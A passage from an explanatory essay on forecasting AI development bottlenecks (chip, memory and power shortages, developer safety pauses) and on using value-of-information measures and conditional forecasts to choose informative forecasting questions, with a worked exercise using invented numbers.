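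The shortage arrived sooner than that because the 12% covers several generations of manufacturing, and the newest had much less spare capacity than the average. The newest AI chips need the 3-nanometre process, and CNAS reports that use of TSMC's lines for it rose from about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to nearly 100% by the end of the year. TSMC also reserves capacity for steady customers such as Apple, so AI companies can't simply outbid everyone else.

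### Memory supply in 2026

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory also found in phones and laptops. It takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so making more of it leaves fewer wafers for other products. CNAS reports that the price of some DRAM rose more than 600% in 2025 and that analysts expected the shortage to shrink the 2026 market for personal computers by 11% and the market for smartphones by 13%.

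Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate memory production. They cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when it was losing them money. By spring 2026 they had sold most of that year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Patel expects no significant new factories until late 2027 or 2028, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

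Supply was growing extremely fast during the shortage, but demand grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped, a measure of how quickly they can move data, has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Chips were still scarce in late 2026, although Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second.

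### The forecast about lithography

Patel's prediction for 2028 to 2030 rests on a calculation that others can check. The machines in question use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. For one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips:

- Processors: 55,000 wafers × 20 exposures each = 1.1 million exposures.
- With memory and other chips: about 2 million exposures.
- One machine in a year: 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% running time ≈ 590,000 exposures.
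- Machines needed for each gigawatt a year: about 3.5.

Patel expects about 700 machines to be in use by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The industry was adding 20 to 30 gigawatts a year in early 2026. If that rate doubled annually, it would reach 200 gigawatts a year in about three years, which fits his dates.

It is too early to judge this forecast, but it has the same weak point as the one about text. For simplicity, Patel leaves out improvements in the machines, although they have more than doubled in capability since the early models. He also thinks memory makers will probably learn to build DRAM in many vertical layers by the end of the decade or soon after, which would greatly reduce the number of exposures needed per gigabyte.

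### The dispute over power

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast that power would probably be the first limit on training runs was for 2030, so the bottleneck's shift to chips in 2026 doesn't refute it. Patel challenges it more directly. He thinks Americans can supply all the power AI needs because there are so many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that everyone wants, but Patel counts 16 that make gas-powered equipment, and developers can also use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries.

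Most of these cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. By his figures, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50. Some AI companies were paying up to $2.40 an hour to rent one. He also argues that, outside a few hours of peak demand, the American grid has about 20% more capacity than it needs. With batteries or backup plants to cover those hours, data centres could use about 200 gigawatts of this spare capacity.

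The cost argument is convincing, but the remaining obstacles are mostly permits and time. Patel concedes that the rules make it hard to free up the grid's spare capacity. Much of his evidence is equipment orders, totaling hundreds of gigawatts, rather than working power plants. In the same interview, the host recalled Musk saying that the wait for one turbine part extended beyond 2030. According to CNAS, Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025.

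Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that power might be easier to expand than chip production, and so far that caveat has been more accurate than its ranking of bottlenecks.

### Why GPT-5 broke the trend

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which seemed to support headlines declaring that scaling was dead.

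A general chip shortage doesn't explain this well, because OpenAI's data-centre capacity more than tripled during 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Better returns from post-training are part of the explanation. In Epoch AI's illustration, they cut the pre-training cost of reaching the same performance from $200 million to $20 million.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken more experiments, more specially designed training tasks, and above all more time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. The scarce resources were therefore the time before a competitor's next release and the computing power available for experiments in that time. Neither was among the four constraints in Epoch AI's 2024 study.

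People who expected a larger run had also assumed that the best model would be the one trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, but most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, so estimates of the largest possible run were a poor guide to what the best model would look like.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a hundredfold gap between post-training and pre-training compute would close in eight months. After that, any further increase in post-training compute would require more total training compute.

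### One shortage, different bottlenecks

Statements about what limits AI usually describe the whole industry, but a developer that uses a small part of the supply can keep growing during a global shortage by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half.

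According to Patel, Anthropic had signed fewer long-term contracts for compute than OpenAI because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue disappointed. Its sales then rose much faster than it had planned for, and its earlier caution left it short of compute. In 2026 it was able to relieve the shortage by renting from its competitor xAI, which agreed to provide a whole data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic had perhaps a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the first site alone would add about 30%.

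Google, by contrast, had data centres ready but couldn't get enough of its own chips made. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but its AI division, Google DeepMind, probably had less than half of that. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC to make more of its chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for the following year. Google filled some of the data centres with Nvidia's chips instead.

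The 2024 estimate of the largest training run assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI still had a smaller share than that, even counting the chips it used to serve customers.

### When a developer holds itself back

In August and September 2026, OpenAI held back training and a model release because of concerns about security and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. More chips, power or data would not have removed those concerns.

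Estimates of physical ceilings did not account for this, because they assumed that a developer who can carry out a training run will do so. Kokotajlo's hypothetical didn't cover it either, but one could similarly ask how much sooner transformative AI would arrive if developers could be sure their systems were secure and would stay within their limits.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did account for it in their step on delays that AI itself causes. But that step counts only delays that push transformative AGI past 2043, so a pause of weeks or months barely affects it. Andersson Lipcsey's list also allowed for a choice to go slowly, under regulation. On a capability map, the missing ability could appear as a milestone that developers must reach before a wide release. Cremer and Whittlestone's experts had named interpretability, which is close to that ability.

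A short pause matters little to these forecasts. If a developer's training compute normally grows fivefold a year and its new chips keep arriving during a one-month pause, it can then start a run 1.14 times as large as the one it put off. The delay affects the forecast date about as much as a 14% error in a ceiling. A six-month pause would matter as much as a computing supply less than half the expected size.

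But forecasters can't calculate the length of a pause from a growth rate, as they can the time needed to build a factory. It depends on how hard the safety problem is, what the company counts as a solution, and whether its competitors carry on. One company's pause may hardly delay transformative AI if its competitors carry on, but the whole industry could slow down if they run into the same problem. The constraint may also tighten as systems become more capable, because a failure would do more damage. A forecast that gives every year the same small chance of a pause would miss this.

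### Naming a shortage attracts money

Some predictions fail because people act on them. Villalobos and colleagues expected this in 2024, when leading AI companies spent far more on computing than on data. They thought that spending on new sources and methods would rise as text became scarce, and that these efforts would probably succeed. Similarly, the fivefold growth in packaging capacity doesn't show that people who warned of a packaging shortage in 2023 were wrong. To judge such a warning, we would need to know what would have happened if everyone had ignored it.

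How quickly money helps depends on the supplier:

time to relief = time to notice + time to commit + time to build

Memory supply was slow to respond at every stage. Patel says his firm began warning in 2024 that reasoning models would need much more memory. Prices took about a year to reflect this, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building factories. The factories take two years to build, so the new supply arrives more than three years after the warning. Amazon, by contrast, has built data centres in as little as eight months.

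Suppliers also have to believe that demand will last before they expand. After the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, manufacturers expanded and then found that customers had been placing duplicate orders. Repeated gluts have helped reduce the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three today. Suppliers didn't trust the demand when spending on AI took off after ChatGPT's release, and CNAS finds that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

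A warning of one shortage can help cause another. As CNAS points out, a company that expects to run short of power will order fewer chips, since it couldn't run them, and chip makers will have less reason to expand. This may have contributed to the change from scarce power in 2024 and 2025 to scarce chips in 2026, though nobody has measured how much.

### A new method changes which input counts

With reasoning models, developers needed less new text than forecasters had expected in 2022, so the shortage of text became less urgent. But these models made the shortage of memory worse, because they write out long chains of working before answering, and a chip has to keep all of that text in memory as it goes. Developers therefore needed more memory than manufacturers had planned for in 2023. CNAS expects a similar effect from AI agents that browse the web, because they rely on ordinary processors,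 which could also become scarce.

Researchers can disagree about the present bottleneck for the same reason. In May 2026, CNAS called chip production a binding constraint. That same month, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) stated that human-written text had replaced computing as the main bottleneck. The paper is about pre-training, where more computing is of limited use without new text. CNAS was counting everything AI companies do with chips, including serving customers, which needs no new training text.

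A change of method can also make the usual units misleading. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also includes memory and the connections between chips, so a forecaster who counted only FLOP would have missed much of the growth in capacity.

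### Futile, or worth repeating

This record gives some reason to doubt that predicting bottlenecks is useful. The tightest constraint on new computing changed from packaging to power to chips within three years, so anyone who used a 2023 ranking to plan for 2026 would have prepared for the wrong shortage. The best-known forecast about data changed by four years between its two versions, which came out 19 months apart.

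This is a good argument against relying on an old ranking, but a weaker one against trying to predict bottlenecks at all. The physical inputs that became scarce were nearly all on Epoch AI's 2024 list. Most of the errors had causes a forecaster can look for, such as an average that hid a shortage of the newest wafers, or an assumption that training methods would not change. However, these few cases are not a fair sample, because people remember the bottlenecks that somebody named, and a shortage that ended before anyone noticed it leaves no prediction to check.

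Construction times have also changed less than rankings of bottlenecks. A chip factory takes at least two years to build, so forecasters can already learn a good deal about chip supply in 2028 from the investment decisions of 2026. But a ranking that depends on data centres can go out of date within a year. It therefore makes sense to redo the ranking about once a year, and sooner after a change of method as large as the arrival of reasoning models.

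Repeating a forecast corrects its rankings and estimates much better than it corrects its omissions. An annual review of chips, power, memory and data would have caught the bottleneck's move from packaging to wafers, but forecasters could have repeated it for years without seeing any sign of OpenAI's pauses. To find that kind of constraint, they have to ask what would make a developer stop even if it had plenty of all four.

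## Choosing which evidence to look for

No forecaster has time to study every possible bottleneck in depth. The tightest constraint is often a poor place to start, because everyone may already expect it. In late 2026, forecasters know that AI chips are scarce and have allowed for it. If they learn next year that chips are still scarce, they will hardly change their forecasts.

Forecasters usually do better by starting with the question whose answer would change the forecast most. A question's value of information is the average size of that change, weighted by how likely each answer is. This value is high only if the forecaster is unsure of the answer and would revise the forecast after learning it.

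### Two ways to measure it

The simpler measure uses variance. For an event with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. On average, the answer to a yes-or-no question reduces the variance by:

P(yes) × P(no) × (forecast if yes − forecast if no)²

Dividing this by the starting variance gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer removes. The formula squares the gap between the two forecasts, so doubling the gap makes a question four times as valuable. Doubt about the answer matters less, since for the same gap, a question with even odds is worth only about 2.8 times as much as one with a 90% chance of a yes.

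McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, use a measure from information theory. If U is the outcome they want to forecast and c is a yes answer to the question, then:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U given not c), P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability, q, is from an old one, p:

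KL(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

They then divide the result by the most that anyone could learn, which is the value of being told whether U will happen. This maximum is called the entropy of U:

entropy = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

The final score is a percentage, so the base of the logarithms doesn't matter. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post written with Rajashree Agrawal, gives the first part of this calculation as code. It describes the value as the difference between how often two events would occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated, so a question with no bearing on the outcome scores zero.

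The two measures can give very different results for rare events. One forecaster in the Institute's study gave U a probability of 0.1% and thought that a certain event, which was 0.5% likely, would raise it to 10%. Finding out whether the event happens would remove about 25% of this forecaster's uncertainty by the Institute's measure, but about 5% by the variance measure. The Institute's measure is tied to a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes severely, so it gives more weight to evidence that a tiny risk has become a serious one.

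### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews could produce more informative questions than forecasting websites do. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or its risks, and three were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range forecasts. The outcome they studied was AI causing human extinction by 2100, and they defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

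Each interviewee gave a probability for this outcome and then suggested events that would raise it, usually at three successive dates. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. The team recorded the answers as conditional trees, which are diagrams that branch on whether each event happens and show the probability of the outcome on each branch. Unlike the arrows on a dependency map, the branches don't have to represent causes, because an event can be good evidence about the outcome without causing it.

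The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used their answers to help choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. The team compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold.

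Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = .025). If the two kinds were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. Among questions with later dates, the ratio was eleven, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every website question.

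These are some of the superforecasters' average answers:

| Question | Source | Chance of a yes | Effect of a yes on the risk | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI kill over a million people by 2050, without an effective response? | Interviews | 6% | × 23 | 6.3% |
| Will AI shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or similar activities by 2030? | Interviews | 16% | × 13 | 3.6% |
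| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 33% | × 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Will AI pass a demanding Turing test before 2030? | Website | 43% | × 1.1 | 0.3% |
| Will machines match human intelligence before 2040? | Website | 53% | × 1.0 | 0.1% |

The superforecasters were most uncertain about the last question, but its answer would barely have changed their estimate of the risk. They thought the first event was unlikely, yet it scored highest because it would have changed their estimate so much.

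The interviews also turned up subjects missing from the websites. Existing questions fully or mostly covered only two of the experts' 31 suggestions about alignment. Interviews may therefore help fill gaps in the list, which repeating a forecast doesn't do.

### How far to trust the result

The study was about extinction, so its ranking of questions doesn't carry over to transformative AI. For example, a disaster that killed a million people might make extinction seem more likely but transformative AI seem further away, because governments would probably respond with strict regulation. A forecaster looking for bottlenecks should use the same method but ask experts about transformative AI.

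The ninefold advantage also sounds more impressive than it is, because the popular questions were so uninformative. The average interview question for 2030 removed only a little over 1% of the uncertainty. The ratio also depends heavily on one forecaster. The question about AI shutting people out of banking and voting scored 3.6% mainly because the forecaster described above gave it 25%, while the other seven forecasters averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the ratio would fall from nine to roughly six.

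The comparison also gave the interview questions an advantage. The team chose much of its interview shortlist for high value of information, based partly on quick forecasts by the same eight people who later scored it, but chose the website questions for their popularity. The result shows that interviews followed by careful selection can produce better questions than popularity does, but not that a typical interview question would beat a popular one. Differences between individual questions for 2030 were not statistically significant, so a larger study could easily rank them differently.

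People also find conditional forecasts difficult. Some of the superforecasters first gave answers implying that U and another event together were more likely than U alone, which is impossible, and the survey software had to prompt them to try again. Their opinions weren't very stable either. Of the seven who took a follow-up survey in early 2024, two had raised their estimates of the risk about fourfold since July 2023, a bigger change than most of the questions would have produced.

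The experts valued different evidence from the superforecasters. On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 17%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The most informative question for the experts was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070, which scored 14.7% with them and 0.4% with the superforecasters. Only four to six experts answered each question, so even this difference could be partly noise. But the value of information depends on what somebody already believes, so no single ranking will suit everyone.

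When two people disagree, they can look for a question whose answer would bring them closer together. McCaslin and colleagues call the expected reduction in disagreement the value of discrimination, and calculate it as the present disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known. It can be negative, because some answers would drive people further apart. For Sanders and his critic Paul, learning how much AI will speed up its own development might bring their forecasts together, while news about wars or depressions might move both forecasts equally.

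### Writing indicators from stories of slow progress

Forecasters can also find questions by imagining that progress has been slow and working out why. One forum comment gives two such stories. In the first, AI adds to ordinary economic growth, but companies never make bets large enough to transform anything. This is because their methods and hardware are too specialised, they need huge, infrequent investments, they can't keep much of the profit, and they don't know whether a new method will work at scale. In the second, AI drives growth, but the rest of the economy holds it back. AI works well in only some fields or has little room left to improve, physical processes take time, and theory can't replace experiments.

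The comment then lists things we might observe and gives each a sign. A plus means that the observation makes one of these causes of slow progress more likely, and a minus means that it makes the cause less likely. For example:

| Observation | Sign | Cause of slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Second-tier developers stay about one large training run behind the leaders | + | Companies can't keep the profits |
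| Progress is very uneven across different fields | + | AI works well in only some fields |
| Models improve greatly through training while people use them | − | AI needs huge, infrequent investments |
| Robots can move around and handle objects reliably | − | Physical processes take time |
| AI designs markedly better experiments than current methods do | − | Theory can't replace experiments |

This approach leads to questions that a list of physical inputs would miss. Someone who starts by counting chips and power plants is unlikely to ask how far the second-best developers are behind the best, although the answer affects whether investors will pay for the next generation of models.

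To judge how much a sign should change a forecast, and not only in which direction, the forecaster has to estimate how likely the sign would be if the story were true and if it were false. If the slow story starts with a 50% chance, and we would see uneven progress in 80% of slow worlds and 70% of fast ones, seeing it raises the chance of the slow story only to 53%. If the figures were 60% and 20%, it would rise to 75%. Many observations that fit a slow story well fit a fast one almost as well, so they are poor indicators even when they sound convincing.

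People can even be wrong about whether an observation counts for or against a story. One reader of a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's study wondered why the experts thought extinction would be more likely after a harmful AI incident, since the incident might frighten governments into acting. The Institute replied that very few experts had answered the question, and that in another of its projects, a largely overlapping group had expected more violent incidents to reduce the risk, mostly for the reader's reason. Writing down why an observation should count for or against a story helps other people notice the opposite argument.

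Several of the comment's indicators concern specialised hardware, and a single trend could produce all of them. Counting each as separate evidence would be the same mistake as treating correlated steps as independent.

Next, the indicator has to become a question with a definite answer. "Models improve greatly through training while people use them" doesn't specify how much improvement, at what, or by when. McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers draft several versions of each question and consider how each could go wrong. Could the answer be yes although the thing the expert had in mind never happened? Could it be no although it did? They also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain, since such a question can't be worth much. A better version of this indicator would be:

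"By the end of 2028, will an AI company have released a general-purpose system that, after a month in an office job, makes at least 30% fewer mistakes on new tasks than a fresh copy given the same written notes?"

The comparison with a fresh copy matters. Without it, a system that merely looked up its old notes could count as having learned.

### Pairing bottlenecks with what might relieve them

A forecaster who studies only the obstacle can overestimate it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, list seven possible bottlenecks together with the forces that might overcome them. They are writing about the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, or ASI, which they describe as AI more capable than large organisations of people. Most of the bottlenecks could also delay transformative AI. The last column of this table gives the related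 questions from their research agenda:

| Bottleneck | What might relieve it | What to research |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good data | Synthetic data, simulations, methods that need less data | Does data that people produce with AI's help improve the next models? |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more construction | When does scaling stop being economically viable? |
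| Neural networks trained by present methods aren't enough | Improved or entirely new methods | What can the missing features of today's systems reveal about the next methods? |
| Research gets harder | AI researchers that need fewer experiments | How much harder does it get, and how much must AI help to make up for that? |
| AI can't form concepts that people don't already have | Large groups of AI systems, learning by interaction | Does training on human data limit AI to human concepts? |
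| Nobody can test superhuman AI well enough to improve it | AI that helps write and mark the tests | How can a test measure general ability beyond the human level? |
| Governments, companies or the public decide to slow down | Commercial pressure and international rivalry | – |

The fourth row shows why the pairing is useful. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. That increase alone would suggest a severe bottleneck, but they also estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months. They accept that these AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments. It is therefore more useful to compare how fast research is getting harder with how fast AI's contribution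 to it is growing than to measure the difficulty alone.

The last row has an empty cell because Genewein and colleagues discuss a deliberate slowdown at length but include no question about it in their list of research questions about bottlenecks. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest asking how often developers delay models they could have trained or released, and for how long. Anyone can start counting these delays from public announcements, although companies may not announce all of them.

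Genewein and colleagues also propose modelling how quantities such as the cost of computing affect one another, then simulating many possible futures to find thresholds that separate one future from another. A threshold found this way is better justified than one chosen because it is a round number.

### A complete exercise

The following exercise applies these ideas to data, algorithms, hardware and energy, using invented numbers. The forecaster starts with a 30% probability that some developer will build transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, by the end of 2035.

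The forecaster writes one question for each input, all with answers due by the end of 2028:

- Question A (algorithms): will models learn on the job?
- Question B (hardware): will the shortage of memory chips last until then?
- Question C (data): will developers be able to generate useful training data for work that a computer can't check?
- Question D (energy): will new American data centres be able to get grid power within two years of applying?

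Memory is the tightest constraint on the list today. Learning on the job is more of an open question. Genewein and colleagues call it a large open problem, but they think the many researchers working on it might solve it without abandoning present methods. The forecaster gives A a 40% chance and B a 90% chance.

For each question, the forecaster then imagines both answers and makes a new forecast for 2035. If models learn on the job by 2028, they have seven years to spread through the economy, and the forecast rises to 54%. If they don't, it falls to 14%. The forecast is 29% if the memory shortage lasts and 39% if it ends.

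These answers have to average out to the original forecast:

- A: 0.4 × 54% + 0.6 × 14% = 30%
- B: 0.9 × 29% + 0.1 × 39% = 30%

People's first answers often don't average out to their original forecast. Suppose the forecaster had answered 60% and 20% for question A. The weighted average would be 36%, so at least one number would have to change, and it might be the original 30%. The computer code in the forum post allows such a mismatch, on the grounds that a question that changes your mind must be informative. In the post's example, somebody starts at 10%, thinks through one related question, and ends up at 13%. But for ranking questions, it is safer to make the numbers agree first. Otherwise, part of a question's score reflects a correction to the starting forecast that any careful thought might have produced.

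The forecaster can also check the conditional forecasts by reversing them. By the forecaster's own figures, models learn on the job by 2028 in 72% of the futures where transformative AI arrives by 2035, but in only 26% of the others. The memory shortage lasts in 87% of the futures where it arrives and 91% of the others. If the forecaster finds any of these figures hard to believe, the conditional forecasts need another look. B is a weak question because the shortage lasts almost as often in futures where transformative AI arrives by 2035 as in those where it doesn't.

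With a starting variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the scores for A and B are:

- A: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.40² = 0.0384, or about 18% of the variance
- B: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.10² = 0.0009, or about 0.4%

Adding the other two questions gives:

| Question | Chance of a yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Variance removed | Institute's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Learning on the job | 40% | 54% | 14% | 18% | 15% |
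| C. Data for uncheckable work | 50% | 38% | 22% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| D. Quick grid power | 25% | 36% | 28% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| B. Lasting memory shortage | 90% | 29% | 39% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The Institute's measure gives somewhat lower figures but the same order. The tightest constraint comes last.

Question A is about 43 times as informative as question B. A factor of 2.7 comes from the forecaster being surer of the answer to B, and the other factor of 16 comes from the size of the updates. The forecasts that would follow the two possible answers differ by 40 points for A but only 10 for B. Even if the shortage were equally likely to end or continue, learning the outcome would remove only about 1% of the variance. A constraint can therefore be uninformative because everyone expects it to last or because relieving it would soon expose another constraint, and the second reason matters more in this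 example.

### Date, wording and cost

Nobody can answer question A today, but the forecaster might get partial evidence before the answer is known. Suppose that in 2027 a research group will test an experimental system in real offices. The trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the answer to A will be yes, and a 20% chance if it will be no. A positive result would raise the chance of a yes to 73% and the forecast to 43%. A negative result would lower them to 14% and 20%. The trial would remove about 6% of the variance, a third as much as the full answer to A would. That is still twice the value of a definite answer to question C, and the trial result would arrive a year earlier.

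An early answer leaves more time to act on it. The highest-scoring question in the Institute's study was about events up to 2050, so it is of little use to someone planning for the next decade. A question due in 2034 might almost settle a forecast for 2035, but the answer would come far too late to act on.

Ambiguous wording lowers a question's value in the same way as an unreliable trial. The criteria for question A might count systems that only keep notes, or miss some that really learn. If this gave the official answer a 20% chance of being wrong, whether the true answer was yes or no, the question would also remove about 6% of the variance instead of 18%. Spending an afternoon clarifying the wording could be more useful than finding several new questions.

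The time and money needed to investigate a question can also change the order. A forecaster can follow memory prices in an hour a month, so question B may be worth tracking despite its low score. The office trial would need a team and a budget. McCaslin and colleagues found their own method expensive, and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Their experts tended to propose dramatic but unlikely events, and the team regretted not asking during the interviews how likely each event was.

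Language models might reduce the effort this takes. In a contest at a 2023 forecasting event, participants judged follow-up questions without knowing whether a person or a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 had written them. On average, they found the model's questions more informative. The contest was far too small to settle the matter, and the model it tested is now very old.

The forecaster also shouldn't add the scores together. If models learn on the job from a few examples, developers need less synthetic data, so the answer to A contains part of the answer to C. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* points out that two questions can be nearly redundant for one person and separately important for another, depending on the concepts they think with. To measure the overlap, the forecaster has to estimate the chance of transformative AI for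 every combination of answers, and four yes-or-no questions have 16. McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters to do this for four of the best questions, but didn't ask the experts because it was so much work.

The forecaster should recalculate the scores after every important result. If the 2027 trial is negative, question A will have only a 14% chance of a yes, but it will still account for about 12% of the remaining variance. The forecaster will also need to revise the conditional forecasts for the other three questions, which were made when learning on the job seemed more likely.

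### What changes a decision

In other fields, "value of information" usually has a more practical meaning. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024), the guide to a statistical software package, describes it as a decision-theory framework for estimating what more information is worth. Under this definition, information has value only if it might lead someone to a better choice. The same questions can rank in opposite orders under the two meanings.

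Suppose a company that builds data centres can pay an extra $20 million now for a guaranteed supply of memory. Without the guarantee, it will lose $100 million if the shortage lasts. With a 90% chance that it lasts, the expected loss is $90 million, so the company should pay. If it could find out in advance whether the shortage would last, it would pay only when necessary, at an average cost of 0.9 × $20 million = $18 million. The answer to question B is therefore worth up to $2 million to the company. The answer to question A would change the forecast for 2035 much more, but it is worth nothing for this decision unless it also affects the supply of memory or the demand for it.

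That $2 million is the expected value of perfect information, so the company should refuse to pay $3 million for even a flawless report on the memory market. The description of Jackson and Heath's *voi* package also lists a measure for the value of imperfect evidence, such as the office trial, and another for its net benefit after subtracting the cost of collecting it.

Decisions often depend on whether a forecast crosses some threshold. Imagine a government that will pay for a large retraining programme if the chance of transformative AI by 2035 is above 25%. With the forecast at 30%, it goes ahead. A no to question A or C would lower the forecast enough to cancel the programme, but no single answer to B or D would take it below 28%. If the threshold were 35%, the government would hold off, and a surprise on any of the four questions, including an end to the memory shortage, could change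 its mind.
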